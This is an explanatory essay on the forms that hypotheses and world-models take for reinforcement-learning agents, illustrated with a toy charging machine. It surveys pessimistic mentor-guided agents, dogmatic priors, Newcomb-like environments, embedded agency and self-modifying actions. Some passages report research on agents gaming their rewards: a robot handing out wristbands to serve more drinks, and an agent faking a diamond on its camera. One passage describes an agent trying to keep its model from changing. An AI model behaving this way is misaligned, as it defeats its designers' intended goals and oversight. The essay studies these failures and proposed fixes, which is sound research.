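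The agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so it cannot go on learning a lot forever. An episode's expected information gain is at least the probability of handing over multiplied by IG, and so at least the square of that probability divided by η. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the expected sum of these squares over all episodes is at most:

η × H / (w(μ) × w(π^h))

H is the entropy of the prior over pairs of a world-model and a mentor policy, and π^h is the mentor's true policy. With two equally likely world-models, two equally likely mentor policies and η = 1 per bit, the limit is 1 × 2 / (1/2 × 1/2) = 8. On average, the probability of handing over is then 0.1 or more in at most 800 episodes. The agent may still ask for help infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

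The agent's predictions become accurate under both its own policy and the mentor's, so in the limit it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. But it may stay wrong about actions that both it and the mentor avoid. If the mentor never waits ten times in a row, the agent may never learn whether the machine jams.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter accept that some hypotheses will stay untested, and design an agent that allows for the worst of them. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models.

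Suppose 110 steps remain and the posteriors are 50% for the original machine, 40% for the jackpot machine and 10% for the jamming machine. The table gives the expected total reward of two policies:

| Policy | Original | Jackpot | Jamming | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between WAIT and PRESS | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| WAIT ten times, PRESS twice, then continue in the way that suits the results | 25.5 | 100 | 0 | about 53 |

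An agent that plans with the mixture tries the ten WAITs. A 95% pessimistic agent must include all three models, since the first two cover only 90%. The worst case for ten WAITs is then 0, so the agent prefers to alternate. An 85% pessimistic agent ignores the jamming machine but still prefers to alternate, because ten WAITs would earn two fewer units of reward on the original machine. So pessimism discourages experiments even when none of the models the agent considers predicts a disaster.

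The agent would miss every jackpot without help, so it too has a mentor. At each step it draws a world-model and a mentor policy at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value of following that policy in that model. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to 0.

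They also prove that the predictions of all the models in the pessimistic set converge to the truth about what will happen under the agent's policy, with the maximum total variation distance approaching 0. The models' predictions can still differ for other policies, so the agent remains cautious after its on-policy predictions have become accurate.

The main safety result uses hypotheses like the jamming machine. Let E be any event that has not yet happened, and let μ_E be a world-model that is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 at every step afterwards. If μ is the original charging machine and E is ten WAITs in a row, μ_E predicts the same rewards as the jamming machine. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio between their weights. If the agent's share is high enough, μ_E stays in the set. Any policy that causes E at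 once then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time by itself:

1 − (1 − share) / w(μ_E)

If μ_E has a prior of 1%, a share of 99.99% gives a probability of at least 99%. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know about it in advance. But the program that detects E must be simple enough for μ_E to belong to the model class. If μ_E has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent has to consider almost all of its hypotheses. Many steps with the mentor in control could raise the weights of μ and μ_E together, but the ratio between them would still come from the prior. The theorem also requires every real reward to be above some positive minimum, so the charging machine would have to give a small reward even when the lamp stays dark.

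The mentor can still cause E. Extreme pessimism also doesn't turn the agent into a copy of the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between them. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. It therefore earns more reward than the mentor, but an observer could tell the two apart.

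The agent is intractable unless the model class is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long it takes to match the mentor. In the interview, Cohen mentions RAMBO, a more practical design by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that learns from a fixed set of recordings. It trains one neural network to maximise reward and another, the model of the environment, to minimise that reward while still fitting the recordings. Cohen thinks a larger version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

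### Dogmatic priors

A hypothesis that predicts low rewards for untried actions can also trap an agent in a bad policy. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct such a prior for any computable policy π. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this the dogmatic prior because AIXI, to avoid this outcome, follows π as if it were an ideology.

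Suppose the punishing environment has weight 1 − ε, the usual mixture has the remaining ε, and values lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so the weight of the punishing environment never falls. Deviating has value 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the usual mixture, so its overall value is at most ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so.

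For example, let π be the policy of waiting three times before every press, which earns about 0.22 per step on the charging machine. If the agent is 99% sure that any deviation will jam the machine, it expects at most 0.01 per step from deviating, so it keeps following π and never finds out that alternating earns 0.25. But if π is to WAIT forever, the agent expects no reward from following it and has nothing to lose by pressing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the general condition that the expected future reward from π must not fall too close to zero.

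The same thesis describes an "indifference prior" for agents that care about only a limited number of steps. It makes every policy equally good over those steps, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The dogmatic prior makes one policy clearly best, but whoever chose the prior also chose that policy. More experience does not help here, since the agent gathers only the kind of experience that π produces.

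The dogmatic prior and Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem rely on nearly the same hypothesis, that the world behaves normally until the agent does something new and then gives no reward. The pessimistic agent can rule out this hypothesis because it has a mentor. If the mentor regularly alternates, the agent sees that the machine does not jam, and the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0. AIXI has no mentor, so under the dogmatic prior it would have to take the forbidden action itself to learn that the action is harmless.

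## Other forms a hypothesis can take

The signature ν: H* × A ⇝ O × R makes the reward an output, takes the agent's actions one at a time, and returns a single probability distribution. A designer could change any of these features to express things that this signature cannot, but doing so makes learning or planning harder.

### Where the reward comes from

If the world-model outputs rewards, the agent has to learn about them just as it learns about the lamp, and two hypotheses can predict all the same observations but different rewards. A designer who already knows what the agent should achieve can instead have the world-model output only observations, and use a fixed function to assign a value to each history.

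*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a POMDP without rewards as its "world model" and allows the reward function to be any map from complete histories to numbers. The usual sum of rewards for single steps is a special case. For example, a designer could give a ten-step history of the charging machine the value 1 if the lamp lights exactly once, and 0 otherwise. A fixed reward for each light can't produce this value, because a second light has to cancel the reward for the first.

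Each arrangement can reproduce the other. We can remove the reward from a world-model's output by treating it as part of the observation and using a fixed function that adds up the rewards. Conversely, if the interaction has a last step, the environment can give the whole value of the history as a reward at that step. The main difference is what the agent has to learn. With a fixed function, the agent knows the value of every complete history from the start and is uncertain only about which histories its actions will lead to.

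Armstrong and O'Rourke need whole histories for rewards that depend on events the agent might manipulate. Their example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. If it earns reward both for giving wristbands correctly and for serving people who wear one, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. They fix this by replacing "has a wristband" in the reward for drinks with "would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". The robot cannot influence this, because it depends only on the person's age. The reward function estimates the age from the complete history, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. But the estimate comes from the world-model, so the reward is no longer independent of the hypothesis.

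Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to functions of finite or infinite histories. Some of these functions leave the agent without a best policy. In one example, the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step always gives a larger reward. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which means that as a history grows, the values of all its possible continuations must get arbitrarily close together. The example violates this condition because an agent that has not yet acted, however long it has waited, may still end up with 0 or with almost 1.

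Most research on MDPs and POMDPs makes the reward a function of the environment's state, as Hutter noted in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. An agent could receive a reward of 1 for every step that leaves the cell charged, whether or not it can see the cell. It would calculate its expected reward from its belief state, and its best policy would be to WAIT forever. Such a reward lets a designer specify a result in the world, not just a number received through a camera, which is the distinction between the distal and proximal models.

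However, two machines with the same world-model can now give the same policy different expected rewards. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the machine has a successful toss stored for the next WAIT. The agent can earn this reward on the machine with stored tosses but not on the two-state machine, and it can't find out by experiment which machine it has. The designer also has to define the reward for the states of every hypothesis in the class, and the states of different hypotheses may have little in common.

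In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed making the reward a function of the agent's belief state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this idea using an agent that is rewarded for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can stick a picture of a diamond on its own camera lens by visiting a certain square. A reward based on the latest image would count the fake diamond. A reward based on the whole history can avoid this, because the history also contains the agent's actions. In the extreme, the agent could be rewarded only for the exact actions that bring the real diamond to the goal, but a designer who knew those actions could program them directly.

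A belief-based reward relies on the agent to interpret the images. The pictures can come off the lens, so the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict its future images well. A belief state summarises the history, so a function of the history can express any task that this kind of reward can. A belief-based reward also fails if the reward function misreads the beliefs. If the agent's model changes, the same history may lead to a different belief state and a different reward, so the agent may try to keep its model from changing. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if it will always use its current model.

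### Models without a reward

A world-model can also leave out the reward, so that the same hypothesis can be used for many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, one can work out such a model from its choices alone.

The environment is an MDP without rewards, so the model consists of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A subgoal might be to reach a certain state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ for goals of depth up to n if its chance of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

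The proof offers the agent bets. Suppose the charging machine has a gauge that shows the cell's state, and a researcher wants to know how often a WAIT charges an empty cell. She gives the agent this goal: either start with WAIT and have at most k of the first 100 WAITs on an empty cell succeed, or start with PRESS and have more than k succeed. The agent can't influence how many succeed, so its first action shows which result is more likely. If half of all WAITs on an empty cell succeed, an optimal agent starts with PRESS when k is 49 or less, and with WAIT when k is 50 or more. The researcher can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches.

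For an estimate P̂ of the true probability P, the theorem gives:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 1/2 and goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and at most about 0.07 for one with a failure rate of 1/2. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the maximum error for an optimal agent is about 0.003, three times P.

The result holds only for agents whose goals take several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state will WAIT if it wants a charged cell and PRESS if it wants an empty one, whether a WAIT succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, such an agent's choices don't determine the transition probabilities, even roughly.

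They also tested their method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as the goals got deeper, at about the rate in the theorem.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The jamming machine violates the last condition, since nothing can repair it once it has jammed. Any environment whose states are whole histories also violates it, because the agent can never return to an earlier history. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the state and chooses its actions without randomness.

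*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirements that the agent see the state and choose deterministically. An agent that chooses at random must have a failure rate below 1/2, because tossing a coin between the two sides of a bet always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about the environment. Goals must still refer to the state, so the agent may achieve one without noticing, and to bet well it must know the probabilities of events it cannot see.

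Cifuentes points out that full recovery fails if the goals refer only to observations. For example, every policy has the same chance of achieving any such goal on the machine with stored tosses as on the two-state machine. The same agents are therefore optimal for both, and their choices cannot reveal which machine they have.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world-model. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world-model, but not that the agent plans with it. The theorem applies only to agents that accept many goals, so it doesn't cover Kim and Lee's agent, which has no explicit world-model and pursues a single reward.

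### With and without a slot for the agent's choice

All these models have a slot for the agent's choice: someone supplies an action, and the function returns probabilities for what follows. A hypothesis can also describe the agent and its environment together, as one process that needs no input. Either kind can cover one step at a time or whole timelines, which gives four forms:

| | One step at a time | Whole timelines |
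|---|---|---|
| Slot for the agent's choice | a starting distribution over states, and a function S × A ⇝ O × S | a function from policies to distributions over histories |
| No slot | a starting distribution over states, and a function S ⇝ S | one distribution over timelines |

Here O includes any rewards. A world-model, like a transducer, works one step at a time and takes an action as input, with histories as its states.

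A hypothesis without a slot can describe the charging machine together with an agent that alternates between WAIT and PRESS. The pair has three states: "empty, about to WAIT", "empty, about to PRESS" and "charged, about to PRESS". The first state leads to each of the other two with probability 1/2, and both lead back to it.

Under ordinary probability, the chain rule turns the probabilities of single steps into probabilities of whole timelines, as it did for world-models. If the hypothesis leaves the actions open, one first has to choose a policy, and the chain rule then gives the history distribution described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

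Division again recovers the individual steps. If there is no slot, this gives a function S ⇝ S only if the present state contains everything relevant to the next state. Otherwise, the state has to include more of the past. Alternatively, we can draw a complete timeline at the start, store it in the state and reveal one item at each step, much like tossing all the coins in advance in the factory example. If there is a slot, the division may give different answers for different policies, in which case no world-model reproduces the hypothesis.

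Adding probabilities for the actions turns a world-model that takes actions as input into a distribution over timelines, and conditioning on the actions makes them an input again, as with joint distributions over actions and percepts. Conditioning gives the right predictions unless whoever chose the actions had hidden knowledge, like the expert with the gauge. The distribution alone does not show whether they had such knowledge.

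Conditioning also requires the action to have a probability above 0, so the process with the alternating agent doesn't define what would happen if the agent pressed when it was about to WAIT. In their paper on decision theory, Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to leave some uncertainty about the agent's own actions, even though its policy is deterministic. But a hypothesis without a slot can describe the agent as one more part of the world, which matters if no clear boundary separates the two.

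### Functions from policies to histories

A function from policies to histories can describe environments that react to the policy itself. Let F be such a function, and let F_π be the distribution it gives for policy π. Assume that F_π gives probability 0 to any history with an action that π would never choose. Every world-model provides an F of this kind, since one can combine it with each policy in turn. To find out when F comes from a world-model, let C_π(h) be the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in a history h. If this product is above 0, the environment's contribution to the probability of h is:

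N_π(h) = F_π(h) / C_π(h)

If F comes from a world-model ν, then F_π(h) = C_π(h) × ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ), and N_π(h) equals ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ), which does not depend on π. So F can reduce to a function of actions only if N_π(h) is the same for every policy π that could produce h.

This condition is also sufficient. If it holds, we can write N(h) without the policy. The probability of h is the sum of the probabilities of its extensions by one step, and dividing this sum by C_π(h) gives:

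N(h) = Σ π(a | h) × Σ N(hae), where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over percepts

The equation holds for every policy that can produce h, including one that is certain to take a particular action a next. The outer sum then has only one term, so N(h) = Σ N(hae) for each action a. This is the chronological condition, so N is a world-model.

Some versions of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, violate the condition. The agent can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or also take a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to one-box, and is empty otherwise.

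*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses smaller amounts, 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of what the agent then does. The history "one-box, 10" therefore has probability p × p. Dividing by the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, leaves N_π(h) = p, which is 1 for an agent that always one-boxes and 1/2 for one that tosses a coin. Both agents can produce this history, but N_π(h) differs between them, so no function from actions to percepts describes the environment.

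The predictor here reads the agent's probabilities. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary model would suffice if the predictor instead predicted the act itself with 99% accuracy and the agent could not randomise in a way the predictor did not foresee. That model would give the opaque box a 0.99 probability of being full after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing.

Causal decision theorists would reject this model for planning. They would assign the same probability to the money being there after either action, because the box is already full or empty. Everitt and colleagues point out that the story does not determine which function from actions to percepts is right. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

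Over several steps, even deterministic policies can violate the condition. Suppose the factory runs a copy of the agent's program before delivery, and installs a dead cell if the program would ever press twice in a row. One agent alternates between WAIT and PRESS, and another waits once and then presses forever. Both start with WAIT, then PRESS, but the chance of a light at the second step is 1/2 for the alternating agent and 0 for the other. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) studies environments of this kind, which simulate the agent and respond to what it would do.

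An agent that treats such an environment as an ordinary one can learn a worse policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets an average reward of 10p when it one-boxes and 10p + 5 when it two-boxes. Two-boxing therefore looks better to the agent whatever its current policy. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which falls as the agent two-boxes more often. The agent ends up with 5, whereas always one-boxing would give it 10.

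Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent learns a value for each action, keeps exploring, and settles on a policy, then every action that policy takes is the best available given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to two-box.

An agent avoids this trap if its hypothesis takes the whole policy as input. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built one for a version with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. Their predictor has accuracy α and expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is:

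10 × (p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + 1 − p

Raising p increases this when 20α − 11 > 0, so one-boxing is best if the accuracy exceeds 0.55. The agent chose the best policy on both sides of this threshold, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The main difficulty with this form is learning. In an ordinary environment, data collected under one policy is evidence about every policy that might take the same actions. If the environment may react to the policy itself, that inference needs a further assumption. The agent must also know its own policy to score its hypotheses, because the environment's contribution now depends on that policy and does not cancel in Bayes' rule.

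Policies also far outnumber strings of actions. With two actions and two possible percepts, five steps allow 32 strings of actions but 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion, because a policy must specify an action for each of the 31 percept records that could precede a choice.

### Sets of distributions

Each hypothesis so far gives exact probabilities once the actions or the policy are known. A hypothesis can instead be a set of distributions. Suppose an agent knows only that a WAIT charges an empty cell with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, which may vary from step to step for reasons the agent cannot model. Its hypothesis is then the set of all environments that stay within these limits, including some that no program can compute. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent could never describe its environment exactly. By contrast, neither of the two exact hypotheses in the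 earlier class was true of the machine whose WAIT succeeds with probability 0.6.

A set can give a policy more than one expected reward, so the agent can compare policies by the lowest one. For the charging machine, the worst case is a success probability of 0.4 at every WAIT. Alternating then earns 0.2 per step. Waiting twice before each press earns (1 − 0.6²)/3, or about 0.213, and waiting three times earns 0.196, so the agent waits twice. If the true probability is 0.6, it earns 0.28 per step, which is more than the guaranteed 0.213 but less than the 0.3 from alternating.

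Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but over several exact world-models, and its guarantees hold only if the true environment is one of its hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a single hypothesis is itself a set of world-models.

The theory needs its own rule for learning, because applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose the agent has either machine A or machine B and has no basis for assigning a probability to either. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. If the lamp stays dark, the agent gets a reward of 1 on B and 0 on A. If it lights, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.4 and a gamble that gives 1 on A and 0 on B.

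Before it sees the lamp, the agent prefers to gamble because that plan has the better worst case. The plan is worth 0.9 on either machine, while a plan to take the certain payment is worth 0.94 on B but only 0.36 on A. Once the lamp has lit, the gamble's worst case is 0, so an agent that has updated its hypothesis about each machine separately takes the certain payment of 0.4.

Infra-Bayesian updating stores two more numbers with each distribution. The first is the probability the distribution gave to what happened, and the second is the reward it led the agent to expect from what did not happen. These are 0.9 and 0 for A, and 0.1 and 0.9 for B. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.9 under A and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 under B, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With larger sets, the agent can no longer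 separate its beliefs from its preferences, because the second number depends on its rewards.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a slot machine with two arms. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm could also cost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world, and used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better. In the table, regret is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the world:

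| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but made it earn much less in worlds that were mostly safe. The test did not cover cases where the true world was outside the class, since even the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior gave risky worlds some probability.

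A wide set can also prevent learning. In another test, the first arm's chance of giving a reward lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm because its minimum was higher. It would have done so even if the first arm had kept giving more rewards, because under its hypothesis it had no reason to expect this to continue. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over these ranges would also have started with the second arm.

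AIXI's hypotheses can also serve as sets of probability distributions, if the agent treats the missing probability of a semimeasure as ignorance and plans for the worst case. The value it then gives a policy is a Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approach this value from below if the utility function is continuous and never negative, and if both the semimeasure and the utility function can also be approximated from below. If the agent instead treats missing probability as the chance of death, and rewards can be negative, a program cannot in general approach the value from below.

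### Choosing between the forms

A hypothesis can have more than one type signature, which is a reason to stay neutral and study how to translate between forms. Translating reveals assumptions that are easy to overlook. For example, using the standard signature means assuming that a policy affects the world only through its actions, and it leaves no way to state a hypothesis where this is false. Results about functions from policies to histories cover ordinary world-models as a special case, but not vice versa.

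The standard signature is useful because these assumptions make learning and planning manageable. An agent can learn about many policies from one record and plan by working backwards from the end. Bell and colleagues show that the equation behind such planning fails in Newcomb's problem. But they expect most real situations to depend only partly on the policy, and suggest extending ordinary learning methods to detect and correct the resulting failures.

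One example is a self-driving car that other drivers cut off because they know it is cautious. If the drivers learned this by watching the car, its past actions are in the history, and an ordinary world-model can describe their reaction. A hypothesis needs the car's policy as an input only if the drivers learned about its caution in some other way, such as by reading about the software.

An agent might use the condition on N_π to check which case it is in, by changing how often it takes an action and seeing whether the results of that action change too. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes half the time finds the opaque box full half the time, and if it one-boxes nine times in ten, the box is full nine times in ten. In an ordinary environment with no memory, the results of an action would stay the same however often the agent took it.

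## When the agent is part of the world it models

The signature ν: H* × A ⇝ O × R lets an agent and its environment affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to show what this leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of that world, which can alter her and is too large for her to model in full.

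*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) raises the same objection to the theory of AIXI, in which the environment can affect the agent only through its senses. A real robot at the charging machine is in Emmy's position. The controller that computes its actions draws power, gives off heat and can break.

### A world that contains the agent's equal

No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of the computable environments in its class can contain a second AIXI. A similar difficulty can arise whenever two agents share a world, because each is part of the other's environment. The second agent's policy and the rest of the world together form an ordinary world-model, a function from the first agent's histories and actions to its percepts. The first agent can count on learning to predict the second if its class gives this world-model positive weight. Game theorists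 call this condition a grain of truth.

The second agent needs a grain of truth too, and this makes the requirement circular. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding each agent's policy to the other's class changes both agents' beliefs, and so may change the policies we just added. The classes must therefore already contain the policies that are best for agents whose beliefs are based on those classes. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

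Small classes of policies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. For every t, the class contains the policy that cooperates until step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the policy that never defects first. For any prior over these policies, the best response is also in the class. This is no longer true if the class includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move.

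Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, a device that programs can ask about other programs, including those that use the same oracle. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. The oracle answers as follows:

- 1 if T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p
- 0 if T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p
- otherwise either answer, possibly at random

The last rule prevents a paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers 0, the program always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold in the query, so the rules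 allow a random answer.

The new class contains every environment that a program with this oracle can simulate. Such a program can follow an optimal policy in any of these environments by querying the oracle about which of two actions has the higher value. Exact ties were an obstacle to computing AIXI, but they are harmless here because the oracle can return a random answer and both actions are equally good. The Bayes mixture over the class is also in the class. A program with the oracle can therefore follow an optimal policy for the mixture, and a world containing several such agents is in the class too. Leike and colleagues also prove that one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate these agents, though it cannot compute how close the approximation is.

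A grain of truth makes predictions accurate, but it doesn't guarantee good choices. In matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues use dogmatic priors to make the first player repeat heads, heads, tails forever and the second always show heads. The players average rewards of 2/3 and 1/3, and each comes to predict its own rewards correctly, yet the first would win every round by always showing heads. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. In the long run, they almost always play close to the best response to each other, even if they did not know the game at the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

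Every hypothesis in the new class still takes a history and an action and returns a distribution over percepts, so the grain of truth problem is an objection to the class of computable environments but not to this form of world-model.

### A world larger than the agent

Agents with a reflective oracle have unlimited computing power, but real agents do not. Soares considers a predictor limited to short programs that run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor has to run all of them, so it needs more than t steps per turn itself. Any world that computes the predictor needs at least as many steps, so the predictor excludes that world and assigns probability 0 to its own existence. Raising the limit does not help. With 1,000 programs and a limit of a million steps, the predictor may need a billion steps per turn. If we raise the limit to a billion to include that world, the predictor may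 need a trillion.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent much smaller than its world may know the right laws and starting conditions but be unable to work out what they imply. This is called logical uncertainty. Suppose the lamp lights on the nth press if the nth digit of some very long calculation is odd. An agent that knows this rule has only one world-model left, but it cannot finish the calculation needed to evaluate that function, so it is still unsure whether the lamp will light.

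This failure affects how hypotheses are scored more than it affects their signature. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gave to the record, which it cannot compute. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent knows. Demski and Garrabrant mention logical induction as an early attempt at an alternative. Part of the idea is to require only that nobody can reliably win bets against the agent using facts that are quick to compute.

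Another response is to settle for hypotheses that describe only part of the world, as the sets of distributions in infra-Bayesianism do.

### Actions that change the agent

When an agent plans, it assumes that its policy will choose every later action. Suppose the charging machine has a third button, BOOST, which works only at the first step. Pressing it gives a reward of 5 and sends a surge into the agent's controller, which from then on outputs only WAIT. The cell is empty and 101 steps remain. An agent that plans with the machine's true world-model expects 5 from BOOST and 25 from alternating between WAIT and PRESS for the other 100 steps. Without BOOST it can expect at most 25.25. It therefore chooses BOOST, but because it can then only WAIT, its total reward is 5.

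The world-model correctly predicted that a PRESS after the surge would produce a reward. The mistake was to treat that PRESS as available. A designer can correct this without changing the function's signature by defining "action" as what the undamaged planner would have chosen. The correct function then returns (dark, 0) for every choice after BOOST, so BOOST is worth only 5 and the agent declines it. The same method works for any damage that depends only on the history, such as a controller that starts to act at random. But the agent can't tell from the record which of the two functions to plan with, because no agent ever presses after the surge.

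The method does not work if the world reacts to the agent's computing. In Soares's "Heating Up game", a box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or do a very long calculation to crack the box and take all ten. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Suppose one agent already has the result in memory and another has to work it out. Both crack the box, but the first stays cool and gets ten prizes, while the second overheats and gets none. They could even have the same policy, so neither a function of actions nor a function of policies describes the box for both.

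A world-model could still be right for one agent, as long as the agent's program never changed. A designer could also add actions such as "calculate for another second" and let the heat depend on them. Either way, someone must first notice the extra channel between agent and world. This failure counts against the signature, because it has no input for how the agent arrives at its actions.

An action that improves the controller raises a similar problem. Agents with a reflective oracle already have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how such agents would treat self-improvement.

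### Predicting actions and percepts together

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the term universe for a hypothesis that predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. A universe can represent the surge directly, by giving WAIT probability 1 at every step after BOOST. The paper's agents keep a Bayes mixture over universes and update it on both their actions and their percepts. The mixture contains a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the percept that follows.

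Whether the agent benefits from its self-model depends on how it plans. One version looks for the best policy in the environment model and ignores the self-model, so it may still expect to press the button after the surge. Another version optimises only its next action and uses the self-model to predict its later ones. If that self-model includes the effect of the surge, the agent values BOOST at 5 and declines it if it expects to earn more by carrying on as usual.

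The main argument for joint prediction concerns other agents that resemble the one making the prediction, perhaps because they are copies of the same AI model. Under a simplicity prior, an agent should expect such resemblance. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two copies of it in the same universe takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000.

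Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a universe in which its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice, and 1/2 to one in which the opponent tosses a coin. In both universes, it gives itself an even chance of cooperating. If it cooperates, the opponent also cooperates with probability 3/4, so it expects 2.25. If it defects, that probability falls to 1/4, and it expects 1.75. An agent using causal decision theory would not treat its own choice as evidence about the opponent's. It would use probability 1/2 in both cases, expect 1.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, and therefore defect.

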